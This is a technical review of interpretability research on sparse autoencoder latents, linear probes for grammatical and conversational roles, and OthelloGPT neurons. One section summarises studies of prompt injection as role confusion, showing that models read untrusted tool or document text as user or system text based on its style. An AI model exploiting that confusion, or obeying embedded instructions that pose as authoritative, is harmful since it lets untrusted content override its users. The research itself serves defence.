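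The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has copied the letter information to a later token by then. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench dropped the ablation step and instead measures each latent's contribution to the probe directly, a method that works across layers.

Absorption is part of the broader question of whether latents that fire for separate features still fire when those features occur together. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this on artificial data. Combining features rarely activated unexpected latents, but some expected ones stopped firing. This loss was mild in the most realistic setting, which had 100 features.

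### An extra branch in the tree

Take 1,000 tokens, 100 of which start with S, and suppose that an SAE has absorbed the letter into its latent for "short".

| Tokens | Number | General latent fires on | "Short" latent fires on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forms of "short" | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Other words starting with S | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| Words starting with another letter | 900 | 5 | 0 |

Without absorption, the general latent would fire on all 100 S words, with 100% recall and 95% precision. Absorption lowers recall to 85% but barely changes precision (94%). A tree can restore recall to 100% by adding a split on the "short" latent among the 910 tokens where the general latent doesn't fire. The tree then predicts an S word when either latent fires.

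This tree's second branch describes the SAE and is not evidence that the model treats "short" as a special case. The S direction is in the activation for "short" just as it is for "sand", so a linear probe would need no exception.

If many latents have absorbed the letter, the tree needs another level for each. A tree of depth three can test the general latent and two absorbing latents. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on the first-letter task and found that absorption can be spread across many latents. The absorbing latents mostly responded to single words or stems, and each covered about 1% of the tokens that the general latent missed. Together they covered 50–71% of those tokens. In such a case, two extra splits would recover about 2% of the missed tokens.

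In another SAE, the general latent for "s" missed 682 tokens, and a single absorbing latent, for the fragment "st", fired on 306 of them. A split on that latent would recover many S words but add false positives, because the latent also fires on tokens such as "estanding". Across the SAEs, about half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents don't start with the letter in question. So the pattern in Chanin and colleagues' proof, where the specific concept lies wholly inside the general one, describes only some of the absorption in real SAEs.

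### SAEs with a built-in hierarchy

Several SAE designs try to prevent absorption by treating general and specific latents differently. A Matryoshka SAE puts its latents in a fixed order and has to reconstruct the activation several times, using only the first $m$ latents each time. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) writes the reconstructions as

$$\hat{x}^{(m)} = b + \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i , \qquad m = m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n ,$$

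where $m_n$ is the total number of latents. Suppose the general S latent is among the first $m_1$ and the "short" latent comes later. If the general latent doesn't fire on "short", the first reconstruction lacks the S direction and its error rises. This gives training a reason to keep the general latent active.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs substantially reduced absorption and splitting on SAEBench's tests with Gemma-2-2B, but did not eliminate them. These SAEs were also usually at or near the top on sparse probing, the result that matters most for threshold tests.

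*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy in more directly. Each specific latent has an assigned parent and can fire only if the parent fires, so it cannot replace the parent on any token. In the paper's tests on GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs both had clearly less absorption and splitting than a Top-k SAE. Another design, which selects latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left over, reconstructed activations best but did worse than the Top-k SAE on absorption and splitting. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that a latent covers its whole concept. A drawback of Tree SAEs is that many of their latents never fire.

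### Strong and weak firings

Most of the tests so far check only whether a latent fires. A tree can also split at a higher threshold, and the right threshold depends on what the latent's weak firings mean.

Some weak firings are genuine. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary in their artificial data, absorption became partial.

| Strength of the general feature | Specific feature present | Value of the general latent |
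| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | no | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | yes | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | yes | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | yes | 0 |

A cut-off at zero detects the general feature in three of these four cases, and a cut-off at 0.5 in only one.

Other weak firings have little to do with the latent's main subject. One of Cao and colleagues' latents fires mainly on words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week, but also fires weakly on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". A test for words about time with a cut-off at zero would accept the political words too.

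Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, measured how common this is for Top-k SAEs on a small model, SmolLM2 135M. They sorted each latent's firings into deciles by strength. A person or a language model then saw four passages from one decile and one on which the latent didn't fire, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 latents, people averaged 65% accuracy overall and 78% on the strongest deciles. Language models also did worse on the weakest firings but stayed well above chance, and their accuracy on the most interpretable latents remained above 75% even for those firings.

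A variant of the task used passages that all activated the latent, four from one decile and one from another. If a latent had a single meaning that was either present or absent, strong and weak firings would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% with four passages from the strongest decile and one from the weakest, but scored about 13%, worse than guessing, with the proportions reversed. The strong firings have something in common that the weak ones often lack, so a label based on strong firings may not fit tokens just above a low cut-off.

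For ordinary directions in a model's activations, high cut-offs work much better. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored each token for a concept such as joy by projecting its activation onto a direction, for example one from a linear probe. Many tokens inside a passage labelled joyful scored no higher than unrelated tokens, but a few scored far higher. The researchers attribute this to attention, which they show can widen the gaps between high scores faster than those between ordinary ones.

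The detector takes the highest score in a text and compares it with a cut-off. For most concepts, it worked best when only the top 5–10% of scores inside labelled passages exceeded the cut-off. Its F1 on three text collections was 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45, compared with 0.55, 0.58 and 0.35 for the best alternative, which scored a single vector representing the whole text. Averaging over tokens and prompting the model both did worse.

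SAE latents were the exception. The same detector's F1 barely changed over a wide range of cut-offs, and on text it beat the best alternative by less than 0.01. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that SAE training has already suppressed the weak responses that a high cut-off would exclude.

This helps explain why every cut-off in Bricken and colleagues' small tree for harmful biology prompts could be close to zero without hurting the tree much, but a cut-off of zero isn't safe for every latent. If a tree uses a latent's maximum activation over a long text, a single weak firing on "Democrat" is enough to pass that cut-off. Trying several cut-offs and reading the passages just above each one would show whether the weak firings belong to the concept.

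### Latents that drop out when the wording changes

A Top-k SAE can miss a concept in another way, because a latent fires only if its score is among the $k$ highest for that activation. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that fire on a text still fire on a paraphrase. They averaged each text's token activations into one vector and ran the SAE on that. In GPT-2, common latents nearly always kept firing. Of the rare latents, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations, 65% kept firing in an SAE with 3,072 latents and $k = 32$, and 58% in one with 12,288 latents and $k = 128$.

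To find out which change was responsible, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. Width made almost no difference. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the share for rare latents from 65% to 50% on average, even though it improved reconstruction. With a larger $k$, the scores just above and just below the selection boundary are closer together, so a small change in the activation can reorder them. One rare latent ranked last of the 128 selected, then fell to 155th after paraphrasing and no longer fired. Of the latents closest to the boundary, 94% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

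Some rare latents may track exact wording, and these should stop firing when a sentence is reworded. But a threshold test for a topic should give the same answer for both versions of the sentence. Lowering the threshold cannot recover the missed cases, because the SAE has already set the latent to zero. The encoder's score before the selection step may still be usable. In the Top-k SAEs that Zhang and colleagues examined for absorption, the general latent's score was still positive on most of the tokens it missed, but other latents ranked higher.

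Huang and colleagues also tried to fix this by adding a training penalty that applies when a latent active on the original text fails to score clearly above the runners-up on the paraphrase. On new texts, the share of rare latents that kept firing rose from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The penalty added 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the share was already 93%, and had no benefit on Gemma-2-9B.

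### Combining latents

A ReLU latent fires when an activation vector lies on one side of a flat boundary, a region called a half-space. Thresholding the latent at zero therefore gives a linear probe whose weights come from SAE training instead of labels. A tree path that requires several latents to fire selects the region where their half-spaces overlap.

Zhang and colleagues showed that one ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else only if a single flat boundary can. Several latents firing together can separate a concept that a single boundary can't, provided that no outside example lies within the concept's convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all its examples. In a two-dimensional test with one cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and requiring seven latents to fire together raised F1 to 0.89.

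They then took 15 concepts from real data: ten kinds of object in photographs and the five star ratings of Yelp reviews. For each concept, they ranked latents by their individual F1 and required the top k to fire together, with k from 1 to 20. With ReLU SAEs, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with more than one latent. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, five latents raised F1 from 0.45 to 0.77 in one SAE. For one-star reviews, three latents raised it only from 0.54 to 0.59. Only one of the 20 sizes tested is a single latent, so the count of 13 may somewhat overstate the need for combinations.

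When Zhang and colleagues included Top-k SAEs in the comparison, a single Top-k latent gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15 concepts. This doesn't show that one simple boundary was enough, because a Top-k latent must outrank most of the others to fire. Its region therefore has many boundaries, and a split on whether the latent fires summarises a comparison among thousands of scores.

The SAEs in this experiment used vectors from an image model and a text-embedding model, so the counts may differ for a language model's activations. The procedure also left out rules that a tree can express, such as those that join latents with "or". *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on image models. Groups of up to three latents joined by "or" matched human annotations better than the best single latent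 did, but much less well than linear probes did.

### Names that don't fit

The interpretation of a split is only as accurate as the labels on its latents, which usually come from the texts that activate each latent most strongly. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that these texts can be misleading. A neuron's top sentences suggested one simple meaning in one collection of texts and a different one in another.

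Newer labelling methods draw on more of a latent's activation range. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes one from the research group EleutherAI that samples texts from every decile of activation strength, so the label has to cover weak activations too. The examples can still be unreliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that some example texts published with SAEBench's latents do not consistently make those latents fire, probably because the texts were shortened and leave out context that the latents depend on.

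Examples that activate a latent don't show what it misses. Every strong firing of latent 6510 fits the label "starts with S", so finding that it misses "short" requires searching the S words on which it doesn't fire. Examples can also suggest a concept that is close to the right one. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and the researchers say such latents respond roughly to the letter near the start of a token. A written rule for "b" scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the model's whole vocabulary.

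One way to test a label is to change the property it names and keep everything else the same. Klotz and colleagues did this with pairs of bird pictures that differed in one feature, such as a plain or spotted breast, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off with it. As they enlarged their Top-k SAEs, the match between latents and annotations kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but the latents' response to the changed feature peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. The latents that best fitted a name in ordinary pictures were therefore often not responding to the feature itself.

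## Experiments that separate the content of a text from its role

Changing one property while keeping everything else fixed also helps in probing for roles, which is especially hard with ordinary text. A role is a text's function, such as being the subject of a sentence or a user's message to a chatbot. Role is usually correlated with content. For example, people are more often subjects than onions are, and questions come more often from users than from chatbots. A probe for role can therefore score well by detecting content instead.

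As with other confounds, testing on held-out texts from the same collection won't reveal whether a probe detects a text's role or only its content. The researcher needs test texts whose content is typical of a different role, or training texts with the same content in every role.

### Subjects and objects

The first careful experiments of this kind used BERT-type models, which are small and old by current standards. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained probes to distinguish subjects from objects in multilingual BERT. The probes were neural networks with 64 hidden units, which made them more flexible than linear probes. The training nouns came from annotated sentences in 24 languages. Accuracy was highest in layers 7 to 10 of 12, where it passed 90% for most languages. Probes trained on one language and tested on another averaged 83% accuracy at layer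 10, so they had learned more than a list of words.

The probes' errors showed that content still influenced their output. Among nouns with the same role, the probes gave those for living things a 16% higher probability of being the subject. The probes also gave no clear classification for passive subjects, such as "the lawyer" in "The lawyer was chased by a cat". All the training subjects came from active sentences, where the grammatical subject usually also performs the action, so the training data didn't establish which of these two properties the probes should detect.

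A year later, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) separated words from their grammatical roles in English BERT and GPT-2, in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. They first applied a probe to each noun's fixed vector, which the model looks up before it processes the sentence. This probe can only learn which role a word usually has. They called a noun prototypical if its actual role matched the probe's prediction, like "chef" in "the chef chopped the onion".

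Probes were accurate on prototypical nouns from the first layer on. For other nouns, the early layers mainly reflected the word's usual role. The actual role became gradually easier to decode over the first half of the network and outweighed word identity at roughly layer 6 of 12, and the probes were accurate only after the middle layers. The average over all nouns hides this change because most nouns are prototypical, which keeps the average high at every layer.

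The researchers then swapped the subject and object of real sentences, which turns the example into "the onion chopped the chef". Because both versions contain the same words, a probe that relied on the words alone would classify "onion" the same way in both and be right exactly half the time. In the higher layers, the probes classified both versions accurately. This also rules out the explanation that the probes memorised words, a concern with flexible probes that random-label control tasks address in another way.

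A probe could still infer a noun's role from its position, because English subjects tend to come early. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues shuffled the words so that none moved more than two places, then trained and tested new probes. These did little better than chance on non-prototypical nouns, so approximate position was not enough to identify the role. The later layers of both models therefore contain information about grammatical role beyond the noun's meaning and rough position. But the probes used all 768 coordinates, so the result doesn't show that any single coordinate encodes the role.

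### The same words with reversed roles

A single coordinate may be unable to carry the roles of a whole sentence. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe why with an older formalism, the tensor product representation. It calls the content a filler, gives every filler a vector $f$ and every role a vector $r$, and approximates the activation for a sentence as

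$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top\Big) + b .$$

The product $f_i r_i^\top$ is a table of every coordinate of the filler times every coordinate of the role. The operation vec writes the table as one long list, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. If a sentence has subject $a$ and object $c$, reversing them changes $h$ by

$$-\,W\,\mathrm{vec}\big((f_a - f_c)(r_{\text{subj}} - r_{\text{obj}})^\top\big).$$

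The direction of this change depends on the two nouns, so a coordinate that distinguishes "the chef saw the linguist" from its reversal may fail when the nouns are "lawyer" and "author". A linear probe can still identify the subject, because a suitable weighting of the coordinates cancels the object's contribution and leaves $f_a$.

Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They drew subjects and objects from the same list of 77 occupations, so a noun alone did not indicate its role. They recorded the last layer's activation at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Linear probes identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy. The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the activations, so it is a useful approximation but leaves much unexplained.

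Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, got a much less favourable result with BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They wrote 50 sets of sentences like "The man gave the woman the milk", with 12 grammatical structures per set and two versions of each, one with the giver and receiver reversed. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted one activation from the other and used a linear classifier on the difference to predict whether the giver and receiver were the same or reversed. Accuracy was mostly below 60%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures they held out.

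The two studies used different models and also tested the activations for different things. If the formula is roughly right, subtracting a sentence's activations from those of its reversal gives a different direction for each pair of nouns, and the opposite direction if the order of subtraction is switched. A linear classifier may then fail to detect reversals even where a linear probe can identify the subject. Denning and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a simple direction for "reversed", which a threshold test would need, but weaker evidence that the roles are missing from the activations.

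They did find role information in a small set of attention weights. An attention head, a component of an attention layer, assigns weights that determine how much information each token takes from the others. A linear classifier given only ten weights per sentence from one head in BERT's layer 11 reached 79% accuracy, and this varied little with how much the two sentences differed in structure. The head's weight from the verb to the giver was generally larger than its weight from the verb to the receiver. A search through neurons or latents would not include these weights, because they are not coordinates of an activation.

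### The same text in different conversational roles

Chat models add another kind of role. They receive the whole conversation as one stream of tokens, in which tags mark each part as system instructions, a user message, the assistant's answer or tool output, such as a web page. Many models also have a tag for the reasoning they write before answering. In real conversations, the text under each tag has a typical style, so a probe trained on such conversations could learn to recognise the style rather than the role.

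Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, removed this confound from the training data.

1. They took 250 passages of ordinary web text, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. They wrapped every passage in the tags of each of the five roles, which gave 1,250 sequences.
3. They recorded the activations of the passage's tokens and left out those of the tags.
4. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the role from a single token's activation.

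The probe computes the probability of role $r$ as

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}},$$

where $w_r$ holds a weight for every coordinate. These are therefore full linear probes, not threshold tests. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness", and name the others in the same way, with "CoTness" for reasoning (from "chain of thought"). Because assistant answers come after reasoning, they added random filler to the other sequences so that position would not reveal the role. With the text and position the same for every role, only the effect of the tags on the activations could predict the label.

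The researchers then applied the probes to three versions of a conversation about growing tomatoes, using the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b. One version had the correct tags, one had no tags, and one had everything inside a single pair of user tags.

| Text and probe reading | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's messages: Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning: CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
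| Assistant's answers: Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing or changing the tags made little difference. Even inside user tags, the reasoning had an average Userness of only 2%, although the probes were trained on text in which only the tags varied.

A larger test covered 200 conversations and four models. Ye and colleagues had each model write new answers to the users' messages so that the assistant's style would be the model's own. They then put whole conversations inside tool tags. If the probe readings followed the tags, Toolness would be close to 100%.

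| Model | User text: Userness with user tags | with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags | Assistant text: Assistantness with assistant tags | with tool tags | Toolness with tool tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% | 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 2.2% |
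| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 7.2% |

Style outweighed the tag in all four models and across layers. The tag still raised the Toolness of user text from at most 5% to between 9% and 20%. Style's stronger effect matters for security because chat systems rely on tags to keep untrusted text from passing as instructions.

The readings also changed when a text's style changed but its argument did not. When another model rephrased imitation reasoning to remove the target model's characteristic wording, average CoTness fell from 79% to 29%. Even a missing space can be a cue. In one model, reasoning always starts directly after a tag, so its first word has no space before it. The token for "The" without a leading space strongly raised CoTness, while the ordinary token did not.

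### What the style result does and doesn't rule out

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent a role's tag and its style as the same signal. Their data support a slightly weaker claim, that tag and style shift activations in overlapping directions. The probes were trained on web text, which contains little that sounds like a user or a model's reasoning, so this didn't train them to ignore conversational style. A linear probe trained on chat messages in both matching and mismatched tags might find a direction that varies only with the tag.

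The researchers also accepted a probe only if it identified roles correctly in real, correctly tagged conversations, which is a sensible check that it works outside its training data. But style and tag agree in these conversations, so a probe could pass even if it responds to style as well as tags.

Position had an even stronger effect than tags on Systemness in gpt-oss-20b. A correctly tagged system prompt placed at token 100 of an otherwise untagged text had a Systemness of only about 5%, while untagged text near the beginning approached 100%. The probes could not have learned this from their training labels, because position was the same for every role in training. Holding position constant therefore did not make the probes insensitive to position in new text.

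In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) crossed role with form in both training and testing. Each text was either an instruction to carry out or data to process. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" and data after "Summarize this note". They combined 60 such texts with six sets of paraphrases, the two roles, and versions with and without quotation marks, for 1,440 prompts per model. They applied linear probes to the activation at the last token before the model's answer.

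| Test of the probe (AUC) | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Surface features only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New contents | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.534 |
| New set of paraphrases | 0.951 | 0.943 | 0.521 |
| Link between role and quotation marks reversed | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.508 |

The last column comes from a classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, position, punctuation and format. In the third test, quotation marks went with one role in training and with the other in testing, so a classifier that relied on them should have scored well below 0.5. The surface classifier scored 0.508, so it probably learned little from the quotation marks, and the reversal may have been a weaker test than it seems.

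The surface features also left out the words themselves. "Execute" and "Summarize" differ in meaning, and a probe could use that difference even in new paraphrases. This is less of a flaw here than it would be for tags, because the user's wording determines whether the command in these prompts is an instruction or data. Yu and colleagues therefore show that a probe can detect a command's role when the command and its format stay the same. The findings on tags concern a different signal, so the two results don't conflict.

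"Role" can also mean which of two people or messages has authority. *Who is in Charge?* (2025) fitted linear probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would obey. The probes reached AUCs above 0.89, but the direction for conflicts between system and user differed from the directions for three kinds of conflict between social roles. A probe for one kind of authority may therefore not work for another.

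### Readings on text in a fixed template

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026), Gupta and Tembey trained new linear role probes of the same kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They tested whether documents with embedded instructions had higher Systemness than harmless documents. Every document appeared in the same field of the same user message, so neither tags nor layout could separate the two groups.

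| Documents compared with the harmless ones (AUC) | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All documents with embedded instructions | 0.707 | 0.770 |
| Those whose instructions the model followed | 0.822 | 0.802 |
| Those whose instructions it did not follow | 0.631 | 0.757 |

All these figures use the same 1,000 harmless documents in the matched template. The fall from 0.822 to 0.631 on Qwen is therefore a difference between two groups of documents and doesn't measure the effect of matching the template. Gupta and Tembey say comparisons with older Systemness values can't isolate that effect either.

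The results fit the earlier finding that text can shift a role reading even when the tag stays the same. But this design holds only the template fixed, so the documents may differ in wording, length and source. Length could matter if Systemness falls with position in these models, as it did in gpt-oss-20b. The researchers had also replaced some unsuccessful documents (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma) with versions that present the embedded instruction as authoritative, and that wording could itself raise Systemness.

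### Single latents for turns and speakers

Some latents respond to the structure of a conversation. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder to compare Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE, but it reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared set of latents. Of the latents that contributed only to the chat model's activations, 40% fired mainly on the tokens that mark where turns begin and end.

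A threshold test on such a latent could find turn boundaries, but so could a text search for the markers. The test would give little evidence about whether the model represents the role of the words inside a turn. The role probes avoid this problem by leaving out the tag tokens.

Other latents fire more or less often depending on the speaker's voice. *Many Are My Names* (2026) compares how often latents fire when a model writes as its usual Assistant, as one of several other characters, or as the narrator of a story.

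| Latent's description | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overeager assistant | 82.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Being an AI or language model | 94.9% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 98.9% | 47.0% | 21.1% |
| Comforting and validating the user | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0.0% |

Testing whether the first latent fires would separate the Assistant from the other five with a balanced accuracy of about 87%. But the characters also write different things, so the latent may track enthusiastic wording rather than the speaker. The second latent fires most often for the Robot, which suggests that it tracks a subject the Robot and the Assistant share. The third separates all the conversational characters from the story but hardly distinguishes the characters from one another.

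So far, no study seems to have shown that a threshold on one neuron or latent separates conversational roles when the text is identical. The success of linear probes doesn't show this, since they can add up small effects on many coordinates, each too weak for a threshold test. An SAE might gather the effect of a tag into one latent or spread it over many. A researcher could use the 1,250 tagged sequences to find out, by choosing the latent on some passages and testing it on others, including chat messages with mismatched tags.

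## Tests on models whose rules are known

If a latent appears to track who is speaking, researchers have no known answer to check it against, because nobody knows what a chat model computes about speakers. Some researchers therefore train a small model on a board game with exact rules, or fine-tune a language model to follow a decision rule they wrote. They can then calculate the correct label for any input and check whether a probe or a tree has found structure that is really there. Knowing the rule does not reveal how the model computes its answer, because two models can follow the same rule through different computations.

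### Othello from lists of moves

Much of this work uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal if the square is empty and the new disc traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Discs never leave the board, so a game has at most 60 moves.

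*Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves such as "D3" and "C5". It has eight layers (0 to 7) with 2,048 neurons each. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. The model's top predictions are legal more than 99% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the model assigns to illegal moves is low throughout a game, though it rises to 7.1% by move 58.

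A list of moves doesn't show which discs have changed colour, so researchers fitted linear probes for each square to the residual stream to test whether the model represents this. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount that linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" had error rates above 20%, while small neural networks had error rates below 5% in the deeper layers. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer 4 onwards. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found linear board representations even in a model with one layer and one attention head.

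The new labels helped because a disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. This is an XOR pattern, so a linear probe for colour fails even if the turn and the owner are each easy to decode. If the researcher's labels divide up information differently from the model, a simple probe can therefore fail even though the model represents that information in a simple form.

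For each square, Singh and colleagues also removed the two directions that the probe used at layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three labels. By contrast, probes did almost as well without the sentiment neuron. Later layers also use the board directions, since adding them to the activations changes the predicted moves to fit the edited board.

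The 192 directions (three for each of 64 squares) have some structure in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, fitted a probe that scores each pair of a square $s$ and a label $c$ as

$$r_s^\top B f_c ,$$

where $r_s$ is a vector for the square, $f_c$ is a vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and the matrix $B$ is a linear function of the activation. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters of separate linear probes. The learned square vectors also resembled the board, because the distances between rows and columns explained 54% of the variance in how similar two squares' vectors were. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, the figure was still 24%. Part of the geometry therefore came from the games and the design of the probe.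 Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model itself builds its board this way.

One model can also represent the same board fact along different directions. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained a model on two versions of Othello, one with scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the same fact in the two versions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. Applying one rotation per layer raised this to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. The two sets of directions therefore differed mainly by a rotation, and a probe fitted to one version would be of little use on the other.

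Exact rules also give exact labels for mistakes. Cao and colleagues built a detector for illegal moves that needs no labelled examples. It measures how far the activation travels from one move to the next,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert ,$$

where $z_t$ is the layer 5 activation at move $t$, and checks whether these steps, compared with those in legal games, change in length around a given move. The result is a single number, and a threshold on it had an AUC of 0.68. It was better at finding moves that trapped no discs (0.76) than moves onto occupied squares (0.60). The overall figure rose to about 0.75 with the latents of the best of eight SAE designs. Linear probes trained on labelled moves could also tell the kinds of violation apart.

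### Trees that predict a neuron

The board probes predict labels from all 512 coordinates of the residual stream. To find out what single neurons do, Singh and colleagues instead used decision trees to predict a neuron's activation from facts about the board.

1. They described every position with 320 yes-or-no facts. These record whether each square is mine, yours or empty, where the last move was, and which discs it flipped.
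2. For each neuron, they fitted a regression tree of depth four on 6,000 games. Each leaf of such a tree predicts a number, in this case the neuron's average activation over the positions in that leaf.
3. They divided the leaves into "on" and "off" at the cut-off that made the values within each group as similar as possible.
4. They joined the conditions on the path to each "on" leaf with "and", and joined the paths with "or".
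5. They simplified the result. For example, "not yours and not empty" became "mine".

One condition of this kind is "C0 is empty and D1 is yours and E2 is mine". The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a move on C0 is legal when the condition holds. With the finished descriptions, a researcher can look up which neurons should respond to such a pattern.

Singh and colleagues scored each tree by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2} ,$$

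where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ is the average activation. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) had an $R^2$ above 0.7. This is a fairly lenient standard, since a tree can meet it and still leave almost 30% of the variation unexplained.

The trees did better than two simpler methods, lasso and RIPPER. Lasso predicts the activation as a weighted sum of a few facts, and RIPPER learns a short list of "and" rules for whether the neuron is on. A small example shows why lasso does worse. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 when three independent facts all hold, each true half the time, and 0 otherwise. The best weighted sum has an $R^2$ of only 3/7, or 0.43, while a tree of depth three is exact. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations like this.

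The depth limit probably causes the trees to miss some rule-like neurons. A tree of depth four tests at most four facts on any path. The shortest line that makes a move legal involves three facts (an empty square, one of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own), and each additional trapped disc adds one. The tree therefore can't express the full rule for a line with three or more trapped discs. Some of the other 1,135 neurons in layer 5 may follow rules that are too long for the tree, though others may not follow rules.

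A good description of when a neuron fires may also not explain what the neuron does. Singh and colleagues looked at the four neurons whose trees best matched "G2 was flipped". Two wrote "G2 is yours" into the residual stream, and the other two had other effects related to G2.

### Removing the neurons behind a rule

Singh and colleagues tested whether the trees capture what the neurons contribute by replacing the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they deleted these neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

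The researchers also ran a more specific test of whether the neurons for one pattern matter only for that pattern. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one of the two at random as the target, used the trees to find its neurons, and set those neurons to zero. They then compared positions where only the target pattern held with positions where only the other one did. If the trees had identified the right neurons, the move's probability should fall much more in the target positions.

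| Move's probability fell below | All 60 squares: target | All 60 squares: control | 48 outer squares: target | 48 outer squares: control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |
| 5% of its original value | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

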